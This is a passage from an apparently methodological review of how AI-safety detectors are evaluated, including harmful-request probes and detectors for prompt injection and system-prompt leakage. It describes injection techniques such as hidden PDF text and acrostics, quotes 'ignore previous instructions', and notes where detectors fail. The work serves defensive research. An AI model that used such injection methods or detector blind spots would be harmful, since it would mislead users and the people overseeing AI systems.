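The weighted average is 0.70, and the two middle bins supply 89% of the weight. An ordinary AUROC would compare all 39,936 pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer, but only 4,458 of those pairs (11%) have both answers in the same bin. A classifier given only each answer's bin would have an ordinary AUROC of 0.91. The length-controlled figure therefore describes answers of medium length, and provides almost no evidence about whether the detector could recognise a long correct answer. Dahlem and colleagues accordingly call their HaluEval figures the most confounded of the three sets. A better test would need more long correct answers and more short hallucinated ones.

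Small bins are also a weakness. A bin with five hallucinated and five correct answers has 25 pairs, enough to satisfy the rule in step 2, but the AUROC of a useless score in such a bin has a standard deviation of 0.19. The conductance signal had the same direction in every length bin for only 7 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, which the team attributes to noisy estimates in short texts. In the other five, a detector with a fixed direction would do worse than chance in some bins, whatever the cause.

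### Vocabulary and topic

Harmful and harmless requests usually concern different subjects, so a probe can separate them by recognising words such as "malware". *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) controls for subject by pairing each harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic. For example, one request might ask for help adapting a malicious program for unauthorised use, while the other asks for help analysing that program during an authorised investigation.

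The main set, Twin-70, has 70 such pairs. A language model drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair by hand. Schwarz did not train the probes on these pairs. For each of five language models, Schwarz used as the probe's direction the difference between the model's average activations on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and on 100 ordinary ones from Alpaca. Schwarz then used another 100 requests from each dataset to choose the layer and the threshold.

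The probes were almost perfect on a broad test set of 320 AdvBench requests and 250 harmless XSTest prompts written to sound dangerous. Two text-only classifiers using TF-IDF, a weighted word-frequency method, were also almost perfect. Both the probes and the text-only classifiers did much worse on Twin-70.

| Classifier, trained on broad data | AUROC on the broad test | AUROC on Twin-70 |
|---|---|---|
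| Activation probes, five models | 0.996 to 0.999 | 0.701 to 0.860 |
| TF-IDF on short character sequences | 0.987 | 0.567 |
| TF-IDF on words | 0.976 | 0.535 |

The broad test couldn't show that the probes detected anything beyond vocabulary, since a classifier using only word frequencies did nearly as well. On the matched pairs, the text classifiers lost most of their ability to separate the classes, but the activation probes kept some of theirs.

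That ability helped little at the thresholds Schwarz had set. The probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in Twin-70, but also 69% to 99% of their legitimate twins. At the same thresholds, they had flagged at most 1.2% of the XSTest prompts. So a low false positive rate on one set of difficult benign prompts doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. With new thresholds chosen on part of Twin-70, the error rate averaged over the two classes was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

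These results apply to one simple kind of probe. Schwarz also tried a probe that accounts for correlations between activation dimensions, fitted on about 3,000 requests from 43 categories. It had an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on Twin-70 in three models and ranked every pair correctly. With thresholds set on separate data, it still flagged 16% to 26% of the legitimate requests. Schwarz chose this method after seeing how well it ranked the matched pairs, so these results may somewhat overstate its performance.

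### What shuffled pairs measure

With matched pairs, an evaluator can also calculate pair ranking, the share of pairs in which the harmful request scores higher than its partner. Chance is 0.5. Schwarz compared this share with those from 10,000 shuffles, which kept every text, label and score but gave each harmful request a new partner from the same category.

| Model | Twin-70 AUROC | Pair ranking, true pairs | Pair ranking, shuffled pairs | p |
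|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.701 | 0.829 | 0.712 | 0.0004 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.751 | 0.886 | 0.757 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.812 | 0.929 | 0.855 | 0.0031 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.818 | 0.929 | 0.825 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.860 | 0.929 | 0.880 | 0.0504 |

The shuffled figures are far above 0.5, but this doesn't indicate a leak. A shuffled pair still has one harmful and one harmless request, so a probe with any skill should rank it correctly more often than not. Each category has seven pairs, and random pairing matches each harmful request with each of the seven harmless ones equally often, so the expected share of shuffled pairs ranked correctly is the average AUROC within a category.

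Much of the pair ranking doesn't depend on having the exact twin. For Llama, the true pairs exceed chance by 0.329 and the shuffled pairs by 0.212, which is 64% as much. For the larger Qwen model, the shuffled pairs keep 89% of the margin. The rest comes from variation that twins share. Some topics raise the scores of both requests in a pair, and comparing twins cancels this out.

A simple model shows how strong the shared variation might be. Suppose the scores in each class are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the class means differ by δ, and the scores of twins have correlation ρ. The expected pair ranking is then

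Φ(δ / √(2(1 − ρ))),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Shuffling sets ρ to zero. The figures in the table imply a correlation of about 0.65 for Llama and 0.36 for Qwen 2.5 32B. By this estimate, topic affects Llama's probe much more, which would help explain why no single threshold works for all topics.

The p-values therefore test whether twins get similar scores, and a small one suggests that topic or wording influences the probe. Four of the five remain below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for five tests. Testing for skill requires a different shuffle, which swaps the labels within each pair. Llama's probe ranked 58 of the 70 pairs correctly, whereas coin flips would average 35 with a standard deviation of 4.2. All five probes have some skill by this test.

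### Wording that survives matching

The probes' remaining skill could still come from wording. Schwarz trained text classifiers on the matched pairs, keeping both members of a pair on the same side of each split. On held-out pairs, TF-IDF on words had an AUROC of 0.955 and a sentence-embedding model had 0.908. Schwarz also added activations from each of three language models to a prediction based on text alone. This changed the AUROC by −0.002, −0.002 and −0.005, and all three confidence intervals included zero.

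These classifiers may have learned legitimate clues, such as the verbs "deploy" and "analyse". A request to deploy malware has to differ somewhere in its text from a request to analyse it. The classifiers may also have learned habits of the language model that wrote the requests, or of the reviewer who accepted them. In an automated audit, GPT-5.6 Sol rated the topic as matching in 92.9% of pairs but the framing as similar in only 72.1%, so the classifiers could have used differences in framing too.

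Choosing an attention head gave similarly mixed results. Heads that Schwarz selected on the broad data had AUROCs between 0.511 and 0.910 on Twin-70, so a head that scores very well on an unmatched benchmark can be useless on matched pairs. Selecting heads with the Twin-70 labels raised the AUROCs to 0.979–0.984. Selection inflates those scores, but it can't explain most of their margin above chance. With 70 requests in each class, the best of 1,000 independent useless heads would be expected to reach only about 0.66. Some heads therefore do separate the pairs, though they may be relying on the wording.

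### Template and data source

Formatting that differs between the two classes can reveal the label, just as vocabulary can. Gupta and Tembey removed this clue by putting every attack and benign prompt into the same wrapper, which has a fixed system message, a field for the user's task and a field for external content. They also recomputed the benign prompts' activations in this wrapper, because reusing values from an earlier format would have reintroduced the difference. The content inside the wrapper can still differ in length and vocabulary, and they report no text-only baseline to show how much those differences matter.

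Data source is harder to hold fixed because it affects many properties at once. Fomin's probe did worse on datasets it was not trained on, and the broad test in *The Entanglement Wall* drew its harmful and harmless prompts from different collections. Gupta and Tembey also cite *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through screenshots. The study found that length, position or visual appearance could explain a probe's high score.

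Researchers met this problem on a large scale in membership inference, the task of deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. They often can't hold back a random sample of a large model's training data, so they may use texts published after training as the non-members. Dates and new names then reveal which texts are non-members. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that classifiers that never queried the language model outperformed the published attacks on the attacks' own benchmarks.

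A blind baseline of this kind shows that the benchmark can't distinguish the attacks from a classifier of dates or topics. It doesn't prove that the attacks fail, because an attack could use real traces of training and still score lower than the baseline. For attack detectors, the equivalent baseline is a text classifier trained on the same split as the probe. If it matches the probe, the benchmark provides no evidence that reading activations helps. Even if it scores lower, a stronger text classifier might close the gap, so the evaluator should tune the baseline as carefully as the detector.

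Security researchers warned about weak baselines and spurious correlations before language models became their main subject. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that ten pitfalls, including these two, were widespread. A successor on language models, *Chasing Shadows* (2025), checked 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper.

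### Whether an injection was present or obeyed

A detector that only picks up whether an injection is present will do well on any benchmark that compares injected prompts with clean ones, even if it can't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Gupta and Tembey therefore scored obeyed and ignored injections separately. They ran 2,000 injections on a Qwen model and 2,000 on a Gemma model, and had another language model judge each response twice. An injection counted as obeyed only if the response visibly followed the injected instruction. Qwen obeyed 800 of the injections and Gemma 569.

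Besides Attention Tracker and PIShield, whose results on Qwen appeared earlier, they adapted three other detectors to this setting. The first uses a J-Lens to identify the words that the model's activations are disposed to produce, then checks them for concepts such as "injection" and "fraud". The role-confusion detector measures how far the model represents untrusted text as if it were a system message. The exposure probe was trained on runs of AI agents to predict whether the latest tool output contained an injection.

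| Detector | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, ignored | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

Each figure is the AUROC against the same 1,000 benign prompts. J-Lens and PIShield were better at finding ignored injections in both models, while the other three were better at finding obeyed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy for a presence detector to find and for the model to reject.

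A single overall AUROC hides this difference. On all 2,000 Qwen attacks, Attention Tracker scored 0.794 and PIShield 0.793. Each overall score is the average of the detector's AUROCs on the two groups, weighted by group size. If Qwen had obeyed 80% of the attacks instead of 40%, and the AUROC within each group had stayed the same, Attention Tracker would have scored 0.90 and PIShield 0.69.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate obedience, because obeyed and ignored attacks can also differ in wording, length and type. To get more successful attacks for the dataset, Gupta and Tembey took injections that had failed, added a sentence telling the model to treat the injected instruction as the controlling request, and kept only the versions that then worked. These versions account for 234 of the 569 obeyed attacks on Gemma (41%), so a detector could identify many obeyed attacks by recognising the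 added sentence. On Qwen they account for only 53 of 800, yet the five detectors divide in the same way, so the added sentence can't explain the whole pattern.

A more direct control leaves out the benign prompts and compares obeyed injections with ignored ones, so both classes contain an injection. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains one probe to detect injections and another to predict whether the model will obey them. Both probes read how each attention head divides its attention between the instruction and the data. According to Gupta and Tembey's summary, the first probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000, but its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. The second probe averaged 0.953 on that task.

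The second probe could still be using a shortcut. Qin and colleagues vary the developer's instructions, and some instructions make a model much more resistant to injections than others. A probe that identified the instructions could predict how often the model usually fails under them without detecting anything about the particular attack. Comparing obeyed and ignored injections under the same instructions would test for this.

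Their error measures also make the choice of negative class explicit. FPR-S is the share of ignored injections that the defence rejects. If a model obeys 50 of 1,000 injections, a perfect presence detector that blocks them all has an FPR-S of 100%, because it also stops the 950 requests that the model would have handled correctly. Their measure of remaining attack success is the number of obeyed injections that get through, divided by all injections. A defence that misses 25 of the 50 obeyed injections would score only 2.5%, so evaluations should also report the share of obeyed injections that the defence misses.

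### Matching too closely

Matching can remove genuine skill along with a shortcut. Step 3 of the length-controlled AUROC shows how. Suppose a detector responds only to hallucination and ignores length, but hallucinated answers happen to be longer. A line fitted to both classes will slope upwards, because the long answers have high scores. Subtracting it shrinks the true difference δ between the class means to

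δ(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between label and length.

On HaluEval as a whole, r is 0.70, so this step alone would remove 49% of the difference. If the classes are equally common and the detector's scores are normally distributed within each class, with means two standard deviations apart, its AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.74 even though it never used length. Sorting the answers into bins first reduces the loss, because length and label are less correlated within a bin. Even so, some of the drops that Dahlem and colleagues measured may come from losing real skill rather than removing a shortcut.

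One way to avoid this loss is to estimate the trend from a single class. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that describe images. To test whether attention heads behave differently during hallucination, the study compared each hallucinated word with the faithful word closest to it in text position. Removing the usual effect of position, estimated from faithful words only, changed the study's two measures of how consistent the differences were by only about 0.03. In the length example, a line fitted only to correct answers would be flat, and the detector would keep its full AUROC. But the approach needs correct answers across the whole range of lengths, and HaluEval has very few long ones.

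Matching can also remove the difference the detector is meant to find. If two requests for the same malware analysis differ only in whether the person asking has permission, and the text doesn't mention permission, no detector that reads the text or the activations can separate them. A score near 0.5 would then reflect missing information. An evaluator who removes commands from every injection, because commands are rare in the benign documents, may be left with text that is no longer an attack.

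An evaluator can decide whether to match a property by asking if an attacker could change it without weakening the attack, and if legitimate inputs in actual use would share it. Length usually meets both conditions, since an attacker can shorten an injection or hide it in a document of any size. An instruction aimed at the model doesn't meet the first, because the attack depends on it. The phrase "ignore previous instructions" is a useful warning sign in ordinary traffic, but attackers can reword it and security researchers quote it. The main test set should keep the phrase, and a separate matched set should include attacks without it and harmless documents that contain it.

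## What does a near-chance null imply?

A matched set can expose a detector that has already passed a shuffled-label test, because the two controls catch different faults. A shuffled-label result near 0.5 is evidence against faults that would help a detector predict any set of labels. Suppose a developer tunes a detector on the test set, or a splitting bug puts some rows in both the training and the test data. These faults help just as much with random labels, so shuffled runs that repeat the whole pipeline should score above 0.5. If they don't, such faults are absent or small. (Near-duplicate documents are an exception, because a row-level shuffle gives them different labels.)

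A shortcut such as length helps only with the true labels, because shuffling breaks its link to the label too. Both a skilled detector and one that measures length should therefore score about 0.5 on shuffled labels, so that result can't favour either explanation. In terms of odds,

odds of skill over shortcut after the test = odds before × P(near 0.5 | skill) / P(near 0.5 | shortcut),

and the last fraction is close to 1.

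Researchers in other fields also read too much into this result. *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026) trains a network to predict people's scores on a mental rotation test from brain scans. With shuffled scores, the network still fitted its training data but failed on new people. The paper concludes that the result with real scores reflects neuroanatomical signal and not artefacts, memorisation or spurious correlations. But if older people had lower scores and their brains looked different, the network could predict scores by estimating age, and shuffling the scores would break their link to age too.

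### Label, attack and file format

An example with three variables shows the problem. Suppose 500 of 1,000 documents contain an injected instruction, and every label is correct. The attacks are 450 PDFs and 50 Word files, and the benign documents are 50 PDFs and 450 Word files. One detector recognises injected instructions without error, and another flags every PDF. The table gives each detector's average AUROC with its verdicts held fixed.

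| Labels | Attack detector | Format detector |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Shuffled across all documents | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shuffled within each format | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Both detectors score 0.50 under the ordinary shuffle. Shuffling within each format always leaves 450 attack labels among the PDFs, so the format detector's score never changes and its p-value is 1. The attack detector scores 1.00 on the true labels, far above its within-format null of 0.82, so it must use something besides the format.

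The height of this restricted null is a biased measure of how much a detector relies on the shortcut, as *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) shows. An earlier paper, *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018), uses the null's average to measure how much an algorithm has learned from a confounder, a variable linked to both features and labels. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) gives examples in which the restricted null lies away from chance whenever a confounder is present.

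The attack detector shows why. Let a be the direct effect of format on the detector's score, b the effect of the attack, and c the correlation between format and label. With all variables standardised, the 2019 result gives the average covariance between score and label under the restricted shuffle as

ac + bc².

The attack detector ignores format, so a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0.8. The covariance is 0.64, so the null AUROC is 0.5 + 0.64/2 = 0.82, which is high for a detector that never uses format. A restricted shuffle can therefore show that a detector does more than read the shortcut, but the height of the null doesn't show how much the detector depends on the shortcut.

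*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) applies this kind of shuffle to content guards, models that screen text for harmful material. It permutes labels only among prompts of similar length, so a probe that relies on length has no advantage over the null. For each of 200 shuffles, it keeps the highest AUROC from a grid of 64 settings. The number of length groups could affect the result, so the study repeats its ten-group test with five and 20 groups and marks a result as unstable if the decision changes.

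### A perfect score from a wrapper

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) provide a real case in which a shuffled-label test could not have exposed the shortcut. They generated one-page PDFs and added hidden instructions to copies, for example in white text, in tiny type or beyond the edge of the page. A reader sees an ordinary document, but software that extracts the text also picks up the instruction. The dataset has 29,322 files, and 9,774 of them contain an injection. All variants of a base document stay on the same side of the split, and the test set has 973 injected files and 1,946 benign ones.

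Their main detector, a hybrid, combines structural features, such as the amount of off-page text, with the extracted words, after the developers have removed known markers. Its AUROC on the test set was 0.998. They also tried structure-only models and a text-only TF-IDF model.

| Detector | F1, true labels | F1, shuffled labels | AUROC, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.960 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
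| Structure only, XGBoost | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.512 |
| Structure only, logistic regression | 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.481 |
| Words only, TF-IDF | 1.000 | Not reported | Not reported |

One test file in three is an attack, so flagging every file would give an F1 of 0.500. The shuffled F1 scores and the structural logistic regression's F1 on the true labels are therefore about what a useless detector could reach. The null AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.011 on this test set, and all three shuffled AUROCs are within two standard deviations of 0.5.

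TF-IDF had perfect scores, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't count them as evidence of detection. Their software wrapped every hidden instruction in the same policy marker and added a sample identifier. When they audited the TF-IDF model, they found wrapper words and other synthetic words among its most heavily weighted features. A real attacker has no reason to include those words, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how the model would perform in use.

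A shuffled-label test would almost certainly have given the TF-IDF model a score near 0.5, like the hybrid's, but inspecting the weights revealed the difference between the two models.

The hybrid passed the audit with no wrapper words, but the audit rules out only shortcuts the developers knew to look for. Structure alone reached an F1 of at most 0.651, so much of the hybrid's performance must come from the extracted words, alone or in combination with structure. The benign text came from fixed banks of snippets, and its vocabulary may differ from the injected messages' vocabulary in other ways. A TF-IDF model trained on the same cleaned text would show how well vocabulary alone can perform, but the paper doesn't include one.

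The matched controls provide better evidence. Each of the 973 injected files has a benign counterpart made from the same base document, and the hybrid gave the injected file the higher score in every pair. At its threshold, it misclassified about 80 of these 1,946 files (95.9% accuracy). It also made 80 errors on the full test set, 78 of them false alarms. If the threshold was the same, almost all the false alarms came from the matched benign files rather than the other 973 benign files. The false positive rate on the matched benign files would then be about 8%, twice the overall rate of 4%.

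Thienpreecha and Subramanian also held out whole families of attacks. On one family, attacks that hide their message in an acrostic, the hybrid ranked only 42.4% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. The shuffled-label result did not reveal this weakness because it applies only to the kinds of attack in the training and test data.

### What unseen templates add

*The Model's Tell* draws a broader conclusion from its shuffled labels. Its detector, LeakGauge, adds a sentence to the end of the input, such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt". It reads the probability the language model assigns to each token of that sentence, and a small neural network turns these probabilities into a risk score. Another version uses the opening of the protected text instead.

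The developers ran the shuffled-label control on both versions, with 11 language models, two kinds of protected text and four test sets. All 176 AUROCs were between 0.500 and 0.531. They conclude that the real scores reflect structure aligned with the true labels rather than memorisation or contamination of the evaluation.

The first part of this conclusion follows. The control also makes it unlikely that test labels reached the probe directly, for instance through a row that was in both the training and test sets. But a row-level shuffle can't rule out memorisation or contamination through attack templates that both sets share.

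The test sets with unseen texts and templates provide better evidence on both points. The developers reserved 30% of the texts and 30% of the templates for testing. When the text and template were both new, LeakGauge had an AUROC of at least 0.944 for every model, so recognising particular texts or templates can't explain its performance.

These splits also showed that one variant of the detector was weaker. This variant leaves out the added sentence and reads the probabilities of the last 20 input tokens. The table shows the range across the 11 models for attacks on system prompts.

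| Test data | LeakGauge | End-of-input variant |
|---|---|---|
| Seen texts and templates | 0.954 to 0.999 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| New texts | 0.947 to 0.998 | 0.939 to 0.997 |
| New templates | 0.946 to 0.994 | 0.557 to 0.903 |
| New texts and templates | 0.944 to 0.991 | 0.545 to 0.887 |

The two detectors look equally good on familiar templates. Shuffling the labels should bring both down to about 0.5, so only testing on new templates shows that the variant depends on the wording of the known attacks.

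Holding out templates doesn't remove a shortcut that all the templates share. In this test, the benign queries are ordinary factual questions, while the attacks refer to the preceding text. When an unrelated sentence about a weekend trip or the capital of France replaced the leakage sentence, the detector still had AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.863 on new texts and templates. It can therefore partly separate the classes without any mention of leakage.

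The developers therefore built a harder set of 550 benign requests, which ask the model to summarise, copy or reformat user-supplied text. On this set, LeakGauge's AUROC was 0.898 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.900 with GLM-5.2, compared with 0.975 and 0.972 on the ordinary test set with new texts and templates. Changing the added sentence to "The user asks me to reproduce the system prompt" raised the scores to 0.965 and 0.986. The detector does more than notice a reference to earlier text, but the ordinary benign queries had made the original version look better than it was.

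### How near is near chance?

A small test can miss a leak, so an evaluator who wants to claim that the null is near chance should first state a margin, the largest departure from 0.5 that wouldn't matter. The evaluator should then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the average shuffled score. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the claim holds at the 5% level. This is called an equivalence test, and it amounts to two one-sided tests, one at each end of the margin.

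For the hybrid PDF detector, the AUROC of 0.507 from a single shuffle has a 90% interval of about 0.488 to 0.526. This supports a claim that the null is within 0.03 of chance, but not within 0.02. If the true average is exactly 0.5, about 11 shuffles would give an 80% chance of showing that the null is within 0.01 of chance.

Small datasets need many more shuffles. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, a probe that separates people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people had a mean AUROC of 0.507 over 100 shuffles, with a standard deviation of 0.114. The 90% interval for that mean is also 0.488 to 0.526, so 100 shuffles gave the same precision here as one shuffle gave on the PDFs.

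Judging a real score requires the spread of the shuffled scores as well as their average. In the EEG data, a single shuffle could easily score anywhere from 0.28 to 0.73, and the real score of 0.860 was higher than all 100 shuffled ones. A second probe, which separates Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, scored 0.670 against a shuffled mean of 0.517. Nine of its 100 shuffles did at least as well, which gives p = 0.099. According to the study, this control therefore does not establish that the score depends on the labels.

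The margin for calling a null near chance should depend on the claim. A leak that moves the null to 0.52 could hardly produce a real score of 0.998, but it could account for much of a score of 0.55. The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the shuffled results, because otherwise any result can count as near chance.

Reporting the better of two directions makes equivalence harder to check. On LeakGauge's strictest system-prompt test set, with 1,600 attacks and 1,472 benign queries, a useless probe scored this way would average about 0.508. The averages across the 11 models were 0.507 for the version using the protected text and 0.514 for the version using the leakage sentence. The second figure is slightly high, but without the original directions we can't tell whether the scores were mostly above 0.5 or scattered evenly around it.

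### When the real detector scores at chance

A detector can score near 0.5 on the true labels even if its features contain signal, because it may combine them badly or its developers may have fitted it to a different kind of data. Attention Tracker, which averages the focus score over a few selected heads, shows both problems. Its developers chose the heads using 30 sentences written by GPT-4, with and without a simple "ignore previous instruction" attack. For Llama 3, they kept about 0.3% of the heads.

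*Attention Tracker* reports AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 for its detector across five models and two datasets of short prompts. The heads with the largest differences between attacks and normal data were similar in both datasets, and the focus score was only slightly lower on longer data. The paper takes this as evidence that the heads generalise across datasets.

Kawasaki and Lee tested that claim on data from agent settings. They selected heads first on the same kind of synthetic sentences, then on training data from each benchmark. They also built AttnDA, a linear classifier that uses the focus scores of all heads and weights each score by how well it separates the classes in training. The AUROCs below are averages over five models.

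| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic heads | Attention Tracker, heads from same dataset | AttnDA, trained on same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset, short prompts | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject, emails | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent, tool outputs | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo, long tool outputs | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Choosing the heads on similar data was enough to restore good performance on InjecAgent. It barely helped on AgentDojo, yet AttnDA reached 0.94 there with the same focus scores. The attention weights therefore contained information about the attacks, and Attention Tracker's way of choosing and averaging heads lost it.

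The direction of the signal helps explain the loss. Attention Tracker keeps only heads whose focus on the instruction falls during an attack. For Qwen on AgentDojo, focus rose during attacks in 41.7% of the heads, and these heads accounted for 27.1% of AttnDA's total squared weight. On the other datasets, such heads accounted for at most 3.6%. Even when its heads were chosen on AgentDojo, Attention Tracker scored 0.44 with Qwen, while AttnDA scored 0.88. These figures are rough because there were only 51 AgentDojo samples to divide between training and testing. A quarter of the heads did not reliably keep the same sign when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the training data.

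The useful heads did not carry over well from one setting to another. Kawasaki and Lee measured the cosine similarity between the head weights that AttnDA learned for Qwen on different datasets, where 1 means identical proportions and 0 means no overall resemblance. The similarity was 0.80 between two resamples of AgentDojo, but only 0.06 to 0.17 between AgentDojo and the other datasets. When they trained AttnDA on other data, its average AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.62 to 0.65.

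For Llama 3, the focus scores of benign and attacked AgentDojo inputs largely overlapped, so no threshold could have separated them well. If longer inputs lower every focus score, a threshold set on shorter inputs can also fail even though the ranking, and therefore AUROC, remains good. Such a drop may be why Attention Tracker flagged nearly all the clean long documents in the PIShield comparison.

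A high score on one dataset can likewise fail to transfer to others. Kawasaki and Lee trained a logistic regression on activations from LLMail-Inject, and it scored 0.99 on held-out emails but only 0.54 to 0.59 on the other three benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini had created the benign emails by removing the injections from attack emails, so the classifier may have learned to recognise shorter text or traces of the editing. A shuffled-label test on LLMail-Inject would probably give about 0.5 and reveal neither the possible shortcut nor the failure to transfer.

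### Reading the controls together

Different nulls test different explanations, even within one experiment. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which examines claims about how models explain their own answers, uses shuffled labels to test whether the fitting procedure alone could produce an effect. It uses random directions with the same covariance as the activations to test whether any typical direction would produce the same effect.

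The table below combines the controls for a detector. "Near 0.5" means within a margin stated beforehand. The shuffled-attention column is for a detector refitted on features from shuffled attention, because a near-chance result means the opposite for standardised scores.

| Real score | Shuffled labels | Shuffled attention | Matched control | Conclusion permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near 0.5 | Not run | Not run | The inputs predict the labels in this dataset, through skill or a shortcut |
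| High | Near 0.5 | Not run | High | The matched property doesn't explain the score, though another shortcut might |
| High | Near 0.5 | Not run | Near 0.5 | The matched property may explain the score, unless matching also removed what makes an input an attack |
| High | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | High | The detector depends on something that the attention shuffle destroyed, and the matched property doesn't explain the score |
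| High | Near 0.5 | High | High | What the attention shuffle kept, such as attention degree, is enough for a high score |
| High | Above 0.5 but clearly below the real score | Any | Any | The detector uses something beyond whatever raises the null, but this may still be a shortcut |
| High | As high as the real score | Any | Any | The score is not evidence of skill until the evaluator explains the high null |
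| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | This detector doesn't work on this data, but another detector using the same features might |
| Well below 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Any | Any | The features carry information about the labels, but the detector ranks the inputs backwards |
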